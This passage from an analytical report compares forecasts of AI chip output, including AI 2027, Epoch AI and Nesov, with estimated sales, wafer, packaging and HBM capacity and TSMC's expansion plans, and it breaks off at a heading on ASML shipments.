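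Juijn and colleagues expect annual growth in the total power of all AI data centres to fall from around 2.2× now to 1.25× by 2031. Dean's 1.25× instead measures growth in the number of chips produced each year. In Juijn and colleagues' forecast, data centres add about 36 GW in 2026 and 73 GW in 2031, so annual additions grow by an average of 1.15× a year. If performance and efficiency follow Dean's trends, chip area would need to grow about 1.08× a year, roughly the rate at which TSMC's total wafer capacity grew from 2014 to 2023.

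The slowdown is milder in computing power than in gigawatts. If the average chip in use improved by 1.26× a year in operations per watt, growth of 1.6× a year in gigawatts would mean about 2× a year in computing power. That is not far below the 2.25× a year that Dean expected through 2027.

The reasons for the slowdown are weaker than they appear in the published version. The draft extended the forecast to 2031 with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and always levels off. The final growth rate of 1.25× comes from this curve, not from a count of the chips that factories could make in 2031.

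Juijn and colleagues compare their total of 373 GW with an estimate of EUV capacity. They calculate that the world's EUV machines could produce enough chips for 780 to 870 GW between 2026 and 2031, or 390 to 430 GW if half the capacity went to AI. Their forecast is therefore feasible if AI gets half, but the comparison doesn't explain why growth would fall to 1.25×. It also slightly overstates how much must be produced, because about 30 of the 373 GW already existed at the start of 2026.

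The story in Europe 2031 does not affect the world total of AI computing power. In its alternative ending, Europe raises its share from 5% to 15%, but Europe 2031 assumes that this would only redistribute chips, since suppliers are already producing close to the maximum. Its production forecast is therefore easier to judge on its own than Aschenbrenner's figures for 2030.

The 300 GW figure comes from a draft by Juijn and colleagues, who wrote that the AI Futures Project would publish its revised numbers with a scenario called AI 2030. In July 2026 the organisation instead released *AI 2040*, a scenario with a supplement called "Compute in Plan A". The draft predates that release, so the figure may not match the final version.

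The AI Futures Project presents AI 2040, unlike AI 2027, as a recommendation. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. Without government action, it would have arrived in 2030. Chip output after 2029 would depend on the terms of the agreement as well as on what factories could produce.

Since then the team's expected dates for advanced AI have moved for reasons that have little to do with chips. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, later revised to 75%, and expected slower growth in training compute to cause further delay. By November the team had moved its dates earlier because of evidence that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, not because it expected factories to produce more chips. In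 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Dean, now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

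## How do the forecasts compare with the chips made since?

AI chip output has so far grown faster than AI 2027 predicted, at a rate close to the top of the range that Epoch AI gave in 2024. Designers sold about 13.7 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in 2025, while Dean had expected 11 million. Growth seems to have slowed since then, but it is too early to tell whether the slowdown will last.

### How Epoch AI estimates chip sales

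Chip designers rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates most of the numbers from revenue. For Nvidia, it starts with the revenue from AI chips and servers that the company reports each quarter. It splits this between chip models using remarks from earnings calls, then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price. In the quarter ending January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell chips. At $33,000 to $42,000 each, that is 260,000 to 330,000 chips.

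Nvidia reported that by October 2025 it had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.5 million Blackwells. The Blackwell error matters more because each Blackwell has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing Google's estimated payments to Broadcom by an estimated price per chip, based on manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin. The main weakness of this method is the price. Epoch AI's median estimate for the TPUv7 is $12,000, but one research firm put it at $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 1.5 times as many chips.

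The largest known mistake involved Amazon's Trainium2 chip. Epoch AI first estimated, mainly from the size of Amazon's data centres, that the company had 2.5 million of these chips by the end of 2025. In February 2026 Amazon reported 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted that figure, which lowered the estimate of all computing power sold in 2025 by only about 4%. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 sales range from 200,000 to 800,000 chips, but these too are a small part of the total.

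Epoch AI's sales database gives a 90% confidence interval for each chip model in each quarter, and most of these intervals span about a factor of two. Growth rates are more reliable than these intervals suggest, because an error that is the same percentage every year cancels out. If Epoch AI overestimated all of Nvidia's prices by 10%, it would undercount Nvidia's chips in every year but still get the growth rate right. Errors in the price of a new generation of chips don't cancel out, because they affect only the later years.

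### Growth in sales and in the stock

Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures, with later data for the end of 2025 and Amazon's correction, add up to 1.3 million H100e for 2023, 5.0 million for 2024 and 13.7 million for 2025. Annual output grew 3.8× in 2024 and 2.7× in 2025. The 2024 growth factor is somewhat too high because the database covers only Nvidia and Google before that year. Those two companies' combined output grew 3.1× in 2024.

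Epoch AI has published two growth rates for this flow of new chips. In January 2026, it estimated growth of 3.3× a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval: 2.7× to 4.1×). In October, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimated growth of about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023.

The third rate is the growth in the total capacity of all chips sold to date. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that their combined computing power grew 2.6× between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Designers had sold about 12 million H100e by mid-2025, so the total a year later was about 32 million.

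Subtracting the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 leaves about 11 million for the first half of 2026, only about twice the sales in the first half of 2025. This factor is uncertain because 2.6× is rounded. The unrounded figure could be anywhere from 2.55× to 2.65×, which would put sales growth between 1.9× and 2.2×. Even 2.2× is well below the 2.7× growth of 2025.

Epoch AI also finds some evidence that growth has slowed since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may be a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

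### AI 2027's figures for 2025 and 2026

The table compares Dean's forecast with these estimates, in millions of H100e. The 2026 estimates run only to the middle of the year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced in the year, AI 2027 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 |
| Sold in the year, estimated | 1.3 | 5.0 | 13.7 | about 11 by mid-year |
| Stock at year's end, AI 2027 | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 |
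| Sold since 2022, estimated | 1.6 | 6.6 | 20.3 | about 32 by mid-year |

Dean's estimate for 2024, one of the least certain inputs to the forecast, was almost exactly right. Output in 2025 was 24% above the forecast, but the stock was only 13% above it because Dean's starting stock was too high. Dean assumed that other designers, mainly Google, made about 40% of the computing power sold in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Google's share was about 15%.

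Output in 2026 will probably exceed the forecast too. To reach Dean's 25 million, designers would need to sell about 14 million H100e in the second half of the year, roughly 2.5 million more than in the first half. Google's TPUs could supply most of the increase. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter. Together they provide 2 million H100e of computing power, slightly more than all the TPUs shipped in the first three quarters of 2025. To reach Dean's stock of 40 million, designers need to sell only about 8 million H100e in the second half, fewer than in the first.

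The stock would have to grow about 2.2× a year from 32 million H100e in mid-2026 to reach the 100 million in Dean's AI 2027 forecast for the end of 2027. That would require quarterly sales to roughly double each year, so the forecast could still come true even if growth stays at the slower rate of early 2026.

The comparison looks less favourable if Dean's stock means chips already running. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025, fewer than Dean's 18 million. The difference between chips sold and chips running also affects the electricity comparison. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the chips sold so far would draw more than 10 gigawatts, or more than 20 with servers and cooling, while Dean expected 15. If a quarter of the chips were not yet installed, 20 gigawatts would fall to 15.

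### How much the definition of an H100e matters

Epoch AI's 8-bit measure and Dean's total processing performance (speed times number of bits) differ mainly for Nvidia's B300, which is about 1.5 times as fast as the B200 at 4-bit arithmetic but no faster at 8-bit.

Epoch AI's data on chip spending use total processing performance, which gives a higher count of H100 equivalents (H100e) for the B300 than 8-bit speed does. Buyers spent about $32 billion on B300s in the last quarter of 2025, which at $43,000 each is about 745,000 chips. Each B300 equals 2.5 H100s by 8-bit speed and about 3.85 by total processing performance, so these chips count as 1.9 million H100e by the first measure and 2.9 million by the second.

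Measured by total processing performance, all chips sold in 2025 add up to 15.6 million H100e instead of 13.7 million, a difference of 14%. In the last quarter alone the difference was 22%, because B300s made up more of the sales. By this measure, which is Dean's stated definition, output in 2025 exceeded the forecast by 42% rather than 24%. The lower figure is probably fairer, because Dean projected the performance of future chips from their 16-bit speeds, which the B300's extra 4-bit speed does not affect.

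Dean also excludes chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance. This rules out some chips in Epoch AI's database, such as Google's small TPU v5e and Nvidia's H20, a slower version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Removing them lowers output by about 9% in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025, which raises growth in 2025 from 2.7× to nearly 3×. None of these choices would bring 2025 output below the forecast.

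### From computing power back to silicon

Dividing the growth in computing power by Dean's 1.35× a year for performance per unit of area gives the growth in silicon:

2.5 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 1.85× a year in chip area

Nvidia's sales offer a way to check this, because its main AI chips all use dies of about the same size. A Hopper chip has one die and a Blackwell has two. Nvidia also supplied about two-thirds of the computing power sold in 2025. The figures below come from Epoch AI's sales and spending estimates.

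| Nvidia | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold (millions) | 1.3 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 1.2× |
| Dies in those chips (millions) | 1.3 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.9× |
| Computing power (million H100e) | 1.1 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 2.7× |
| Computing power per die (H100 = 1) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1.16 | 1.4× |

The number of Nvidia chips barely grew in 2025, but the number of dies nearly doubled, so counting chips alone misses most of the company's expansion. The growth in dies fits the estimate of 1.85× well. It also fits the growth in CoWoS packaging capacity, which could handle about 2.1 times as many wafers in 2025 as in 2024.

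If Nvidia's published total for Blackwell is right and Epoch AI's estimate is too low, the number of dies more than doubled. But growth slowed during the year, and in the last quarter of 2025 Nvidia sold 1.7 times as many dies as a year earlier.

Export controls explain part of the gain in computing power per die. The H20 has a die as large as the H100's but only 15% of its computing power, and Nvidia sold nearly a million of them in 2024. The US government banned their export to China in April 2025. Excluding the H20, computing power per die grew only 1.2× in 2025, while the number of dies grew 2.3×. The shift from Hopper to Blackwell therefore raised computing power per unit of silicon by less than the historical trend, and more of the growth came from additional silicon.

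Dean expected performance per unit of area to rise from 0.9 to 1.22 times that of an H100 in 2025, which was close to Nvidia's actual improvement. Nearly all of the forecast's error came from the amount of silicon, which Dean expected to grow 1.65×. Packaging capacity grew about as fast as Dean assumed, but the forecast's allowance for harder manufacturing, a factor of 1.2 a year, seems to have been too large for 2025.

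The table sets the forecast growth rates beside the estimates. All growth factors are per year.

| Forecast | Quantity | Forecast growth | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Dies produced | 1.3–2.0× | 1.9× in 2025 (Nvidia only) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Computing power produced | 1.9–2.9× | 2.7× in 2025, 2.5× trend since 2024 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Stock of computing power | 2.3× | 2.6× in the year to mid-2026 |
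| AI 2027 | Chip area produced | 1.65× | 1.9× in 2025 (Nvidia only) |
| AI 2027 | Stock of computing power | 2.25× | 3.1× in 2025, 2.6× in the year to mid-2026 |

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast was also too low for 2024 itself. Epoch AI expected Nvidia to sell 2 million H100s that year, but the later estimate is 2.7 million, including the similar H200. Aschenbrenner's figures are too broad for a strict test. Output in 2024 was 5.0 million H100e, at the bottom of his range of 5 to 10 million, and output in 2026 should match his "tens of millions".

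### Extending the record to 2030

Two years of fast growth make the low end of Epoch AI's 2024 range unlikely. If the number of dies grows 1.85× in both 2025 and 2026, growth would have to slow to about 1.09× a year over the next four years to average only 1.3× a year from 2024 to 2030. To average 2× a year, the top of the range, growth would have to speed up to 2.1× a year.

Much of the forecast range is still possible. If growth fell to 1.25× in 2027, a year before Dean expected such a slowdown, the six-year average would still be about 1.4×. The early lead over the forecasts affects the total stock of chips more than the average growth rate. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast implied a world stock of about 385 million H100e by 2030. The stock was 20 million at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow only 1.8× a year to reach that level by the end of 2030.

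Extending the 2.5× trend to 2030 would be a mistake, because output grew for different reasons in 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI, total spending on AI chips tripled in 2024, and a dollar bought 23% more performance than in 2023. In 2025 spending rose only 1.6×, but a dollar bought 91% more performance as buyers switched to Blackwell. (These figures use total processing performance and adjust for inflation.) Neither a tripling of spending nor a near-doubling of performance per dollar is likely to happen every year.

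The data since 2024 cover only one full transition between Nvidia chip generations. Growth looks faster if the measurement starts just before Blackwell and slower if it ends just before Rubin. A few quarters of Rubin sales would help show whether the slower growth of early 2026 was temporary.

In a longer series that covers only Nvidia, Epoch AI found that the total computing power of the company's chips had grown about 2.3× a year since 2019. This makes that growth rate look less like a product of the recent boom, though the stock was far smaller in 2019 than it is today. Neither this series nor the one since 2024 covers a period in which leading-edge wafers were the main limit on AI chips.

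## How can AI chip output grow faster than the factories that make the chips?

AI chip output can grow faster than factory capacity as long as factories can shift wafers from other customers to AI chips. Forecasters also assume that memory makers can switch lines from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that the leading AI developers can take a larger share of existing chips. All three are one-time gains, because no share can rise above 100%.

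### How much room AI had left in 2025

The four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its 3 nm to 5 nm wafers, according to Epoch AI. At those shares, existing packaging lines could have handled about a tenth more AI chips, while existing wafer lines could have supplied about eight times as many.

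In a later version of the estimate, Epoch AI puts the wafer share at 10% in 2025, up from 7.1% in 2024. (Its announcement of the data gave 11% for 2024 and 2025.) The earlier version's 12% is higher mostly because it assumes a longer delay between wafer and sale. Both versions imply that the four designers used around 400,000 wafers, but the earlier one compares those wafers with an earlier period, when world output was lower.

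Neither version covers all the chips used for AI. Epoch AI does not track chips designed by Meta, Microsoft or Tesla, and it leaves out the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers.

These figures also show that AI had taken little wafer supply from other customers by 2025. The four designers' use rose from roughly 180,000 wafers in 2024 to 380,000 in 2025, a factor of 2.2. World output of these wafers grew about 1.5×, and AI's share of it grew 1.4×. Other customers received about 1.1 million more wafers than the year before. Even if price rises inflate that figure, there is little sign that phone makers were pushed out.

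### Taking wafers from phones and PCs

Epoch AI gave Apple as a precedent for one buyer dominating a process, putting its share of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2023 at 90%. That figure seems to come from a report of advance bookings. DIGITIMES's *Apple devices to occupy 90% of TSMC 3nm capacity in 2023* projected that the first version of the process would make up 90% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity, and reported that Apple had booked nearly 90% of that version. Together, these figures put Apple's share of 3 nm capacity at about 81%, or more if it also bought wafers made with the other version.

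Apple has taken more than half of the capacity of each new TSMC process at launch since 2014, including in 2023, according to *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026).

Apple is a weaker precedent for displacing other customers, because it mostly filled new lines. In 2013 TSMC agreed to build capacity that Apple had promised to use, so no other customer had to give up wafers. Those lines were also small at first, while AI designers would eventually have to take over millions of wafers a year from customers who already use them.

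TSMC has good reasons to favour AI customers. Their chips bring in more money because they are larger and need more complex packaging, and these customers can commit to orders years ahead. In March 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that AI customers were getting clear priority over consumer electronics. Smartphones' share of TSMC's revenue had already fallen from nearly half in 2020 to 29% in 2025, though total revenue was growing quickly over that period.

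SemiAnalysis suggests that moving 3 nm wafers from smartphones to AI chips could ease the shortage of these wafers. It estimates that phones will use 437,000 of them in 2026. Moving 5% of those to AI would let TSMC make about 100,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, or 300,000 more of Google's TPUv7s. Moving 25% would allow about 700,000 more Rubins or 1.5 million more TPUv7s. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, so even a severe cut to phone production would provide a useful but limited boost. The extra chips would also need packaging and memory.

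### When AI would need every wafer

If AI's use of wafers grows by a factor *a* each year and the supply of wafers by a factor *w*, a starting share *s* reaches 100% after

years = ln(1 ÷ *s*) ÷ ln(*a* ÷ *w*)

Starting from a 12% share in 2025, AI would use the entire supply after 5.9 years if its use grew 1.65× a year and supply grew 1.15×. If AI use grew 1.85× a year, the rate suggested by recent chip output, it would take 4.5 years. Both figures assume that the area of working chips per wafer stays the same.

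| Year | AI's share if its use grows 1.65× a year | AI's share if its use grows 1.85× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12% | 12% |
| 2026 | 17% | 19% |
| 2027 | 25% | 31% |
| 2028 | 35% | 50% |
| 2029 | 51% | 80% |
| 2030 | 73% | over 100% |
| 2031 | over 100% | – |

Starting from 10% instead of 12% delays the date by only about half a year. Growth in wafer supply matters far more. If supply kept growing by a third a year, as TSMC's leading-edge shipments did from late 2023 to late 2025, AI would need every wafer after about ten years at the slower rate and six and a half at the faster one.

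The limit would come earlier than the table suggests, because AI is unlikely to get every wafer. If other customers keep as many wafers as they had in 2025 and AI gets all the new ones, growth of 1.65× a year could continue for about four years, and growth of 1.85× a year for a little over two.

The same arithmetic can be used to check AI 2027. Dean put the upper limit on AI's share of capacity in 2027 at about 40%, assuming that AI's use of capacity doubled every year from 3% in 2023 and that no capacity was added. Those assumptions give 48%. If capacity grows 15% a year, as Dean expected, the share is only 27%.

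That path has been reasonably accurate so far. It gives a share of 5% in 2024 and 9% in 2025, compared with Epoch AI's later estimates of 7% and 10%. But Dean was wrong to conclude from a low overall share that wafers were very unlikely to hold back AI chips before 2028.

### Why 3 nm wafers ran short first

SemiAnalysis estimates that AI will use just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares are several times higher than Epoch AI's figure of 12% for 2025, mainly because they cover one process instead of two families of processes.

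Most AI chips sold in 2025 came from the 5 nm family, while phones and PCs used most of the 3 nm wafers. In 2026 all the main AI chip families are moving to 3 nm at about the same time. Nvidia is switching from Blackwell to Rubin, Google has moved to the TPUv7, and Amazon has moved to Trainium3. Designers can't move a 3 nm chip to spare 5 nm lines without redesigning it and accepting lower performance. A shortage can therefore appear while AI's share of all leading-edge wafers is still fairly low.

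SemiAnalysis also counts more kinds of chips in its AI share, including the main processors in AI servers and the networking chips that connect them. Some of these chips are also moving to 3 nm.

A rough conversion puts the two estimates on a similar basis. In the third quarter of 2026, 3 nm brought in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue and 5 nm brought in 28% (黃, 2026, *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*). At Epoch AI's prices of $20,000 and $17,500 a wafer, each node accounts for about half of their combined wafers. AI's 60% share of 3 nm would then be about 30% of the combined total, before adding Blackwell and other AI chips still made at 5 nm.

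That is well above the 17% to 19% in the table for 2026. Some of the difference comes from the extra kinds of chips, but those also use wafers, so the higher figure is more relevant to when wafers run out. Starting from 30% in 2026, AI would need every leading-edge wafer by about 2029.

TSMC can do little to relieve the shortage soon. SemiAnalysis expects the 3 nm lines to run above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, and TSMC lacks the cleanroom space to install many more machines. An additional 3 nm fab in Tainan will not start volume production until the first half of 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). Some phone makers are moving to 2 nm, which frees 3 nm wafers for AI, but AI chip designers will want 2 nm wafers too.

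Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024, but it has since eased. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% to 99% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the winter of 2024–2025 and about 85% in the rest of 2025. TSMC eased the constraint by adding lines, since almost no other customers were using capacity that it could reassign. Designers can also use packaging from other companies, such as Amkor and Intel.

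### Turning ordinary memory lines over to HBM

Memory makers have expanded HBM output partly by converting lines that made ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates the extent of this conversion at the three largest makers.

| End of year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% |
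| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% |

A Samsung executive gave similar figures for HBM's share of DRAM capacity, about 20% now and nearly 30% in 2027, according to 卜 (2026), *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧*. Samsung's own HBM production may grow about 1.4×, from 180,000 to 250,000 wafers a month.

Memory makers give up about three gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte of HBM they make, because HBM needs more wafer capacity per bit. TrendForce's figures imply that it needs 2.5 to 2.9 times as much. SemiAnalysis puts the ratio at about three and expects it to approach four with the newest generation, HBM4.

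This conversion is too slow to support the doubling of raw HBM capacity that Dean assumed. HBM's share of wafers grows 1.22× in 2026 and 1.36× in 2027. For the number of HBM wafers to double in 2027, total DRAM capacity would have to grow nearly 1.5× that year, compared with a record of 1.17× for the chip industry as a whole.

AI companies can't have all ordinary DRAM production switched to HBM either, because their own servers need ordinary DRAM. Nvidia's next server processor, Vera, comes with 1,536 GB of it, three times as much as its predecessor. Some of the production that memory makers could switch to HBM is therefore already supplying AI data centres.

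Converting capacity to HBM also pushes up the price of the remaining ordinary memory. In the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of DDR5, the current standard type of server memory, began to earn more than a wafer of HBM. TrendForce attributes this partly to annual contracts, which keep HBM prices from rising as fast as other memory prices. By July, Samsung and SK Hynix were reportedly giving their flexible capacity to DDR5 and other ordinary memory while still meeting existing HBM commitments (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*).

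AI companies can probably restart the shift from ordinary memory to HBM by paying more. TrendForce now expects the average HBM price to rise 121% in 2027. So a forecast is too optimistic if it assumes that AI companies can draw on ordinary memory lines at a constant cost.

SemiAnalysis calculates that a 25% fall in phone and PC shipments would free 7% of all DRAM bits, equal to nearly 80% of 2026 demand for HBM. Each bit of HBM takes the production capacity of three ordinary bits, so converting the freed lines would add only about a quarter to the HBM supply. SemiAnalysis expects shipments to fall by 10% to 15%, and thinks memory makers have already planned for that.

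A different kind of reallocation helped US designers in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four companies' share of HBM, measured by value, rose from 66% to 90%, so their purchases grew 2.6× while the market grew 1.9×. US export controls had cut sales to China, where companies had stockpiled HBM before the rules took effect in December 2024. The shift did not raise world AI chip output, since many of the Chinese buyers also wanted the memory for AI chips. With their share already at 90%, the US companies can gain little more this way.

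### A larger share for the leading developers

When a developer's share of the world's chips rises, world output doesn't change. The larger share still matters for forecasts of AI progress because the size of the largest training runs depends on how many chips one company can gather.

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 data centre and all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI had estimated that Anthropic had at least 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 alone added as much as 30% to that total using existing chips. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for the two sites.

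OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two start at 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If a leading company's share grows 1.5× a year, as Dean assumes, their combined share would go from 20% to 100% in four years.

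The gain is smaller if more companies compete for it. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power, including Google's and Meta's AI labs, used somewhat less than half of the total, so together they could only slightly more than double their share. The remaining chips are also used for valuable work, such as choosing posts and advertisements on social networks, and their owners may not want to give them up.

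### Growth after the one-time gains

In 2025, Dean and Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, used different methods and both estimated that computing power would grow about 1.55× a year once these gains ended.

According to Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), the training cluster planned for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in 2026 would have about 160 times the computing power of GPT-4's 2022 cluster, an increase of 3.55× a year. The cost of a leading system rose 2.35× a year between 2024 and 2026, to about $25 billion. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks companies could not fund unless AI had become far more capable.

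If spending then stopped growing, growth would come only from improvements in computing power per dollar, at about 1.4× a year. Systems would have grown 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years.

In a comment on the post, Dean objected that this method depends on prices, including chip designers' profit margins, and suggested counting chips instead. The AI 2027 growth rates for chip area, performance per area and share multiply to about 3.3× a year, close to Nesov's figure. Afterwards the share stops growing, and chip area grows only as fast as new fabs allow. Dean's median guesses were 1.3× for chip production and 1.2× for hardware, which multiply to 1.56× a year.

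Dean thought the gap between 1.4× and 1.56× might come from profit margins. If demand weakened, Nvidia would have to cut prices, and the same budget would buy more chips. Nesov replied that margins make up at most about 60% of the cost of a complete system. Eliminating them would shorten the 22 years by less than three, and it could happen only once.

A change in Nesov's assumption about spending closed most of the gap. He reasoned that the largest companies of 2050 could afford about three times as much a year as the largest projects of 2027–2029, and could put two years of spending into one system. Such a system could cost $840 billion, six times the 2028 figure, so spending would grow nearly 1.1× a year.

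| Method | Until about 2028 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov: spending × computing power per dollar | 2.35 × 1.4 ≈ 3.3 | 1.1 × 1.4 ≈ 1.54 |
| Dean: chip area × performance per area × share | 1.65 × 1.35 × 1.5 ≈ 3.3 | 1.3 × 1.2 × 1 ≈ 1.56 |

The agreement is looser than it appears from the numbers alone. Nesov expected spending to crash in the early 2030s and then grow faster from a lower level, rather than grow steadily at 1.1× a year. He was also describing a hypothetical future, one he did not particularly expect, in which AI makes no transformative advance before 2045. Dean wondered whether 1.3× was too high and said that 1.2× for both factors, or 1.44× a year combined, was quite possible. Another commenter doubted that hardware would keep improving at all if chip designers' revenue, and with it their research budgets, stopped growing.

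Dean's 1.3× annual growth is the hardest part to defend over a period as long as 2028 to 2045. It would multiply the area of AI chips produced each year by about 86. If AI already uses 35% to 50% of leading-edge wafers in 2028, taking all the others would only double or triple that area. Fab output would still have to grow 30- to 40-fold.

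## How fast can fabs and lithography tools grow once spare capacity is used up?

Once AI chip designers have taken all the wafers that other customers will give up, their output can grow only as fast as chipmakers add leading-edge capacity. Forecasters usually put this at 25% to 30% a year. Dean expects growth in AI chip production to slow from 1.65× to around 1.25× a year after 2027, and has suggested 1.3× for the years after 2028. Aschenbrenner's wafer figures for 2024 to 2030 imply about the same rate. No chipmaker is known to have expanded wafer capacity by 30% a year for five years. Packaging capacity has grown faster, with TSMC coming close to doubling its own every year for three years.

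### Five years at 1.3×

The table compares the assumed rates with the fastest wafer growth on record over similar periods.

| | Growth per year | Size after five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed, upper end | 1.30× | 3.7 times |
| Assumed, lower end | 1.25× | 3.1 times |
| TSMC, best five years between 1999 and 2009 | at least 1.19×, with mergers | 2.4 times |
| TSMC, 2009–2014 | 1.13× | 1.8 times |
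| World, best 4½ years | 1.12× | 1.8 times |

Dean's growth rates are for AI chips rather than all wafers, so AI chip production could grow that fast for a year or two partly by using a larger share of wafers. After that, chip production can grow faster than wafer production only if yields improve.

Leading-edge output can grow faster than total capacity while chipmakers convert older lines, and TSMC's recently grew by about a third a year. But there are only so many older lines to convert. TSMC shipped 3.4 million leading-edge wafers in 2025 and could process about 17 million wafers of all kinds. At 1.3× a year, its leading-edge output would match its current total capacity in about six years. Long before then, TSMC would need new buildings and many more EUV machines.

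### From decision to working chips

TSMC can build faster than the four to five years that Second and Ho allow for a new leading-edge fab when it already has land and permits. For example, if TSMC decided in 2026 to build the additional 3 nm fab due in Tainan in early 2028, that fab would take about two years.

A fab needs months of further work after its building is finished before it can produce chips in volume. According to 张, TSMC had completed its second Arizona fab by October 2026 and was installing equipment, but volume production will not start until the third quarter of 2027, which is still ahead of the original schedule.

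Installing EUV machines takes up some of that time. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that ASML builds and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, sends it to the customer on several planes, then rebuilds and tests it again. Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year* puts installation and testing at the fab at four to six months, so a machine shipped in the autumn adds little to that year's wafer output.

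New processes add another delay. TSMC expects to begin trial production of A14, the generation after 2 nm, in 2027 and volume production in 2028. Yields also take time to improve, so a new fab produces fewer working chips in its first year than its wafer capacity suggests.

Because of these lags, wafer supply in 2028 depends mostly on fabs already under construction. Chipmakers can still change supply in 2030, but they would have to commit to most of the new fabs within the next year or two.

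### What TSMC is building

TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from an earlier maximum of $56 billion. At that level, its capital spending would have grown about 45% a year since 2024. In October it left this budget unchanged but raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC has not given a figure for 2027, but 张 reports that analysts forecast $75 billion on average, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion.

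A rough calculation shows how much growth that money could buy. At the $50,000 per wafer of annual capacity that TSMC expected to pay for 5 nm in Arizona:

- If TSMC's leading-edge output grows 1.25× a year from 2025, it reaches 6.6 million wafers in 2028. The increase for 2029 then costs about $83 billion.
- At 1.3× a year, output reaches 7.5 million wafers in 2028, and the increase for 2029 costs about $112 billion.

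TSMC would have to spend most of this in 2027 and 2028. The lower rate therefore fits the analysts' forecasts, if TSMC spends nearly everything on new leading-edge wafers. The higher rate would require more spending than any of them expects. Both cost estimates are probably too low, because newer processes need more expensive equipment and TSMC also has to pay for packaging and replacement machines. But TSMC could afford to spend more, since it expects sales of more than $52 billion in the last quarter of 2026, with an operating margin of around 57%.

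C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in October that the company was expanding at unprecedented speed, with nearly 25 projects under construction. Over the next few years it plans 13 plants in Taiwan for advanced processes and packaging, and five or six abroad.

TSMC expects capacity for 2 nm and A16, a closely related process, to grow 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, according to TrendForce. This growth starts from a small base, so it adds much less to total leading-edge capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, 2 nm made up 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue, compared with 61% for 3 nm and 5 nm combined. If 2 nm's share of leading-edge capacity is similar to its share of leading-edge revenue, about 12%, growing it 2.9-fold in two years without adding 3 nm or 5 nm capacity would raise the total by 22%, or 10% a year. Its share of capacity could be higher, because TSMC was still adding lines, but even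 at 20%, the total would grow only 17% a year. The new 3 nm fabs in Tainan and Arizona will add capacity, but not much before 2028.

Packaging is less likely to hold back growth in these years. TSMC expects its CoWoS packaging capacity to grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. Wafer capacity has never grown at close to that rate for even three years.

### ASML's shipments and the machines already in use

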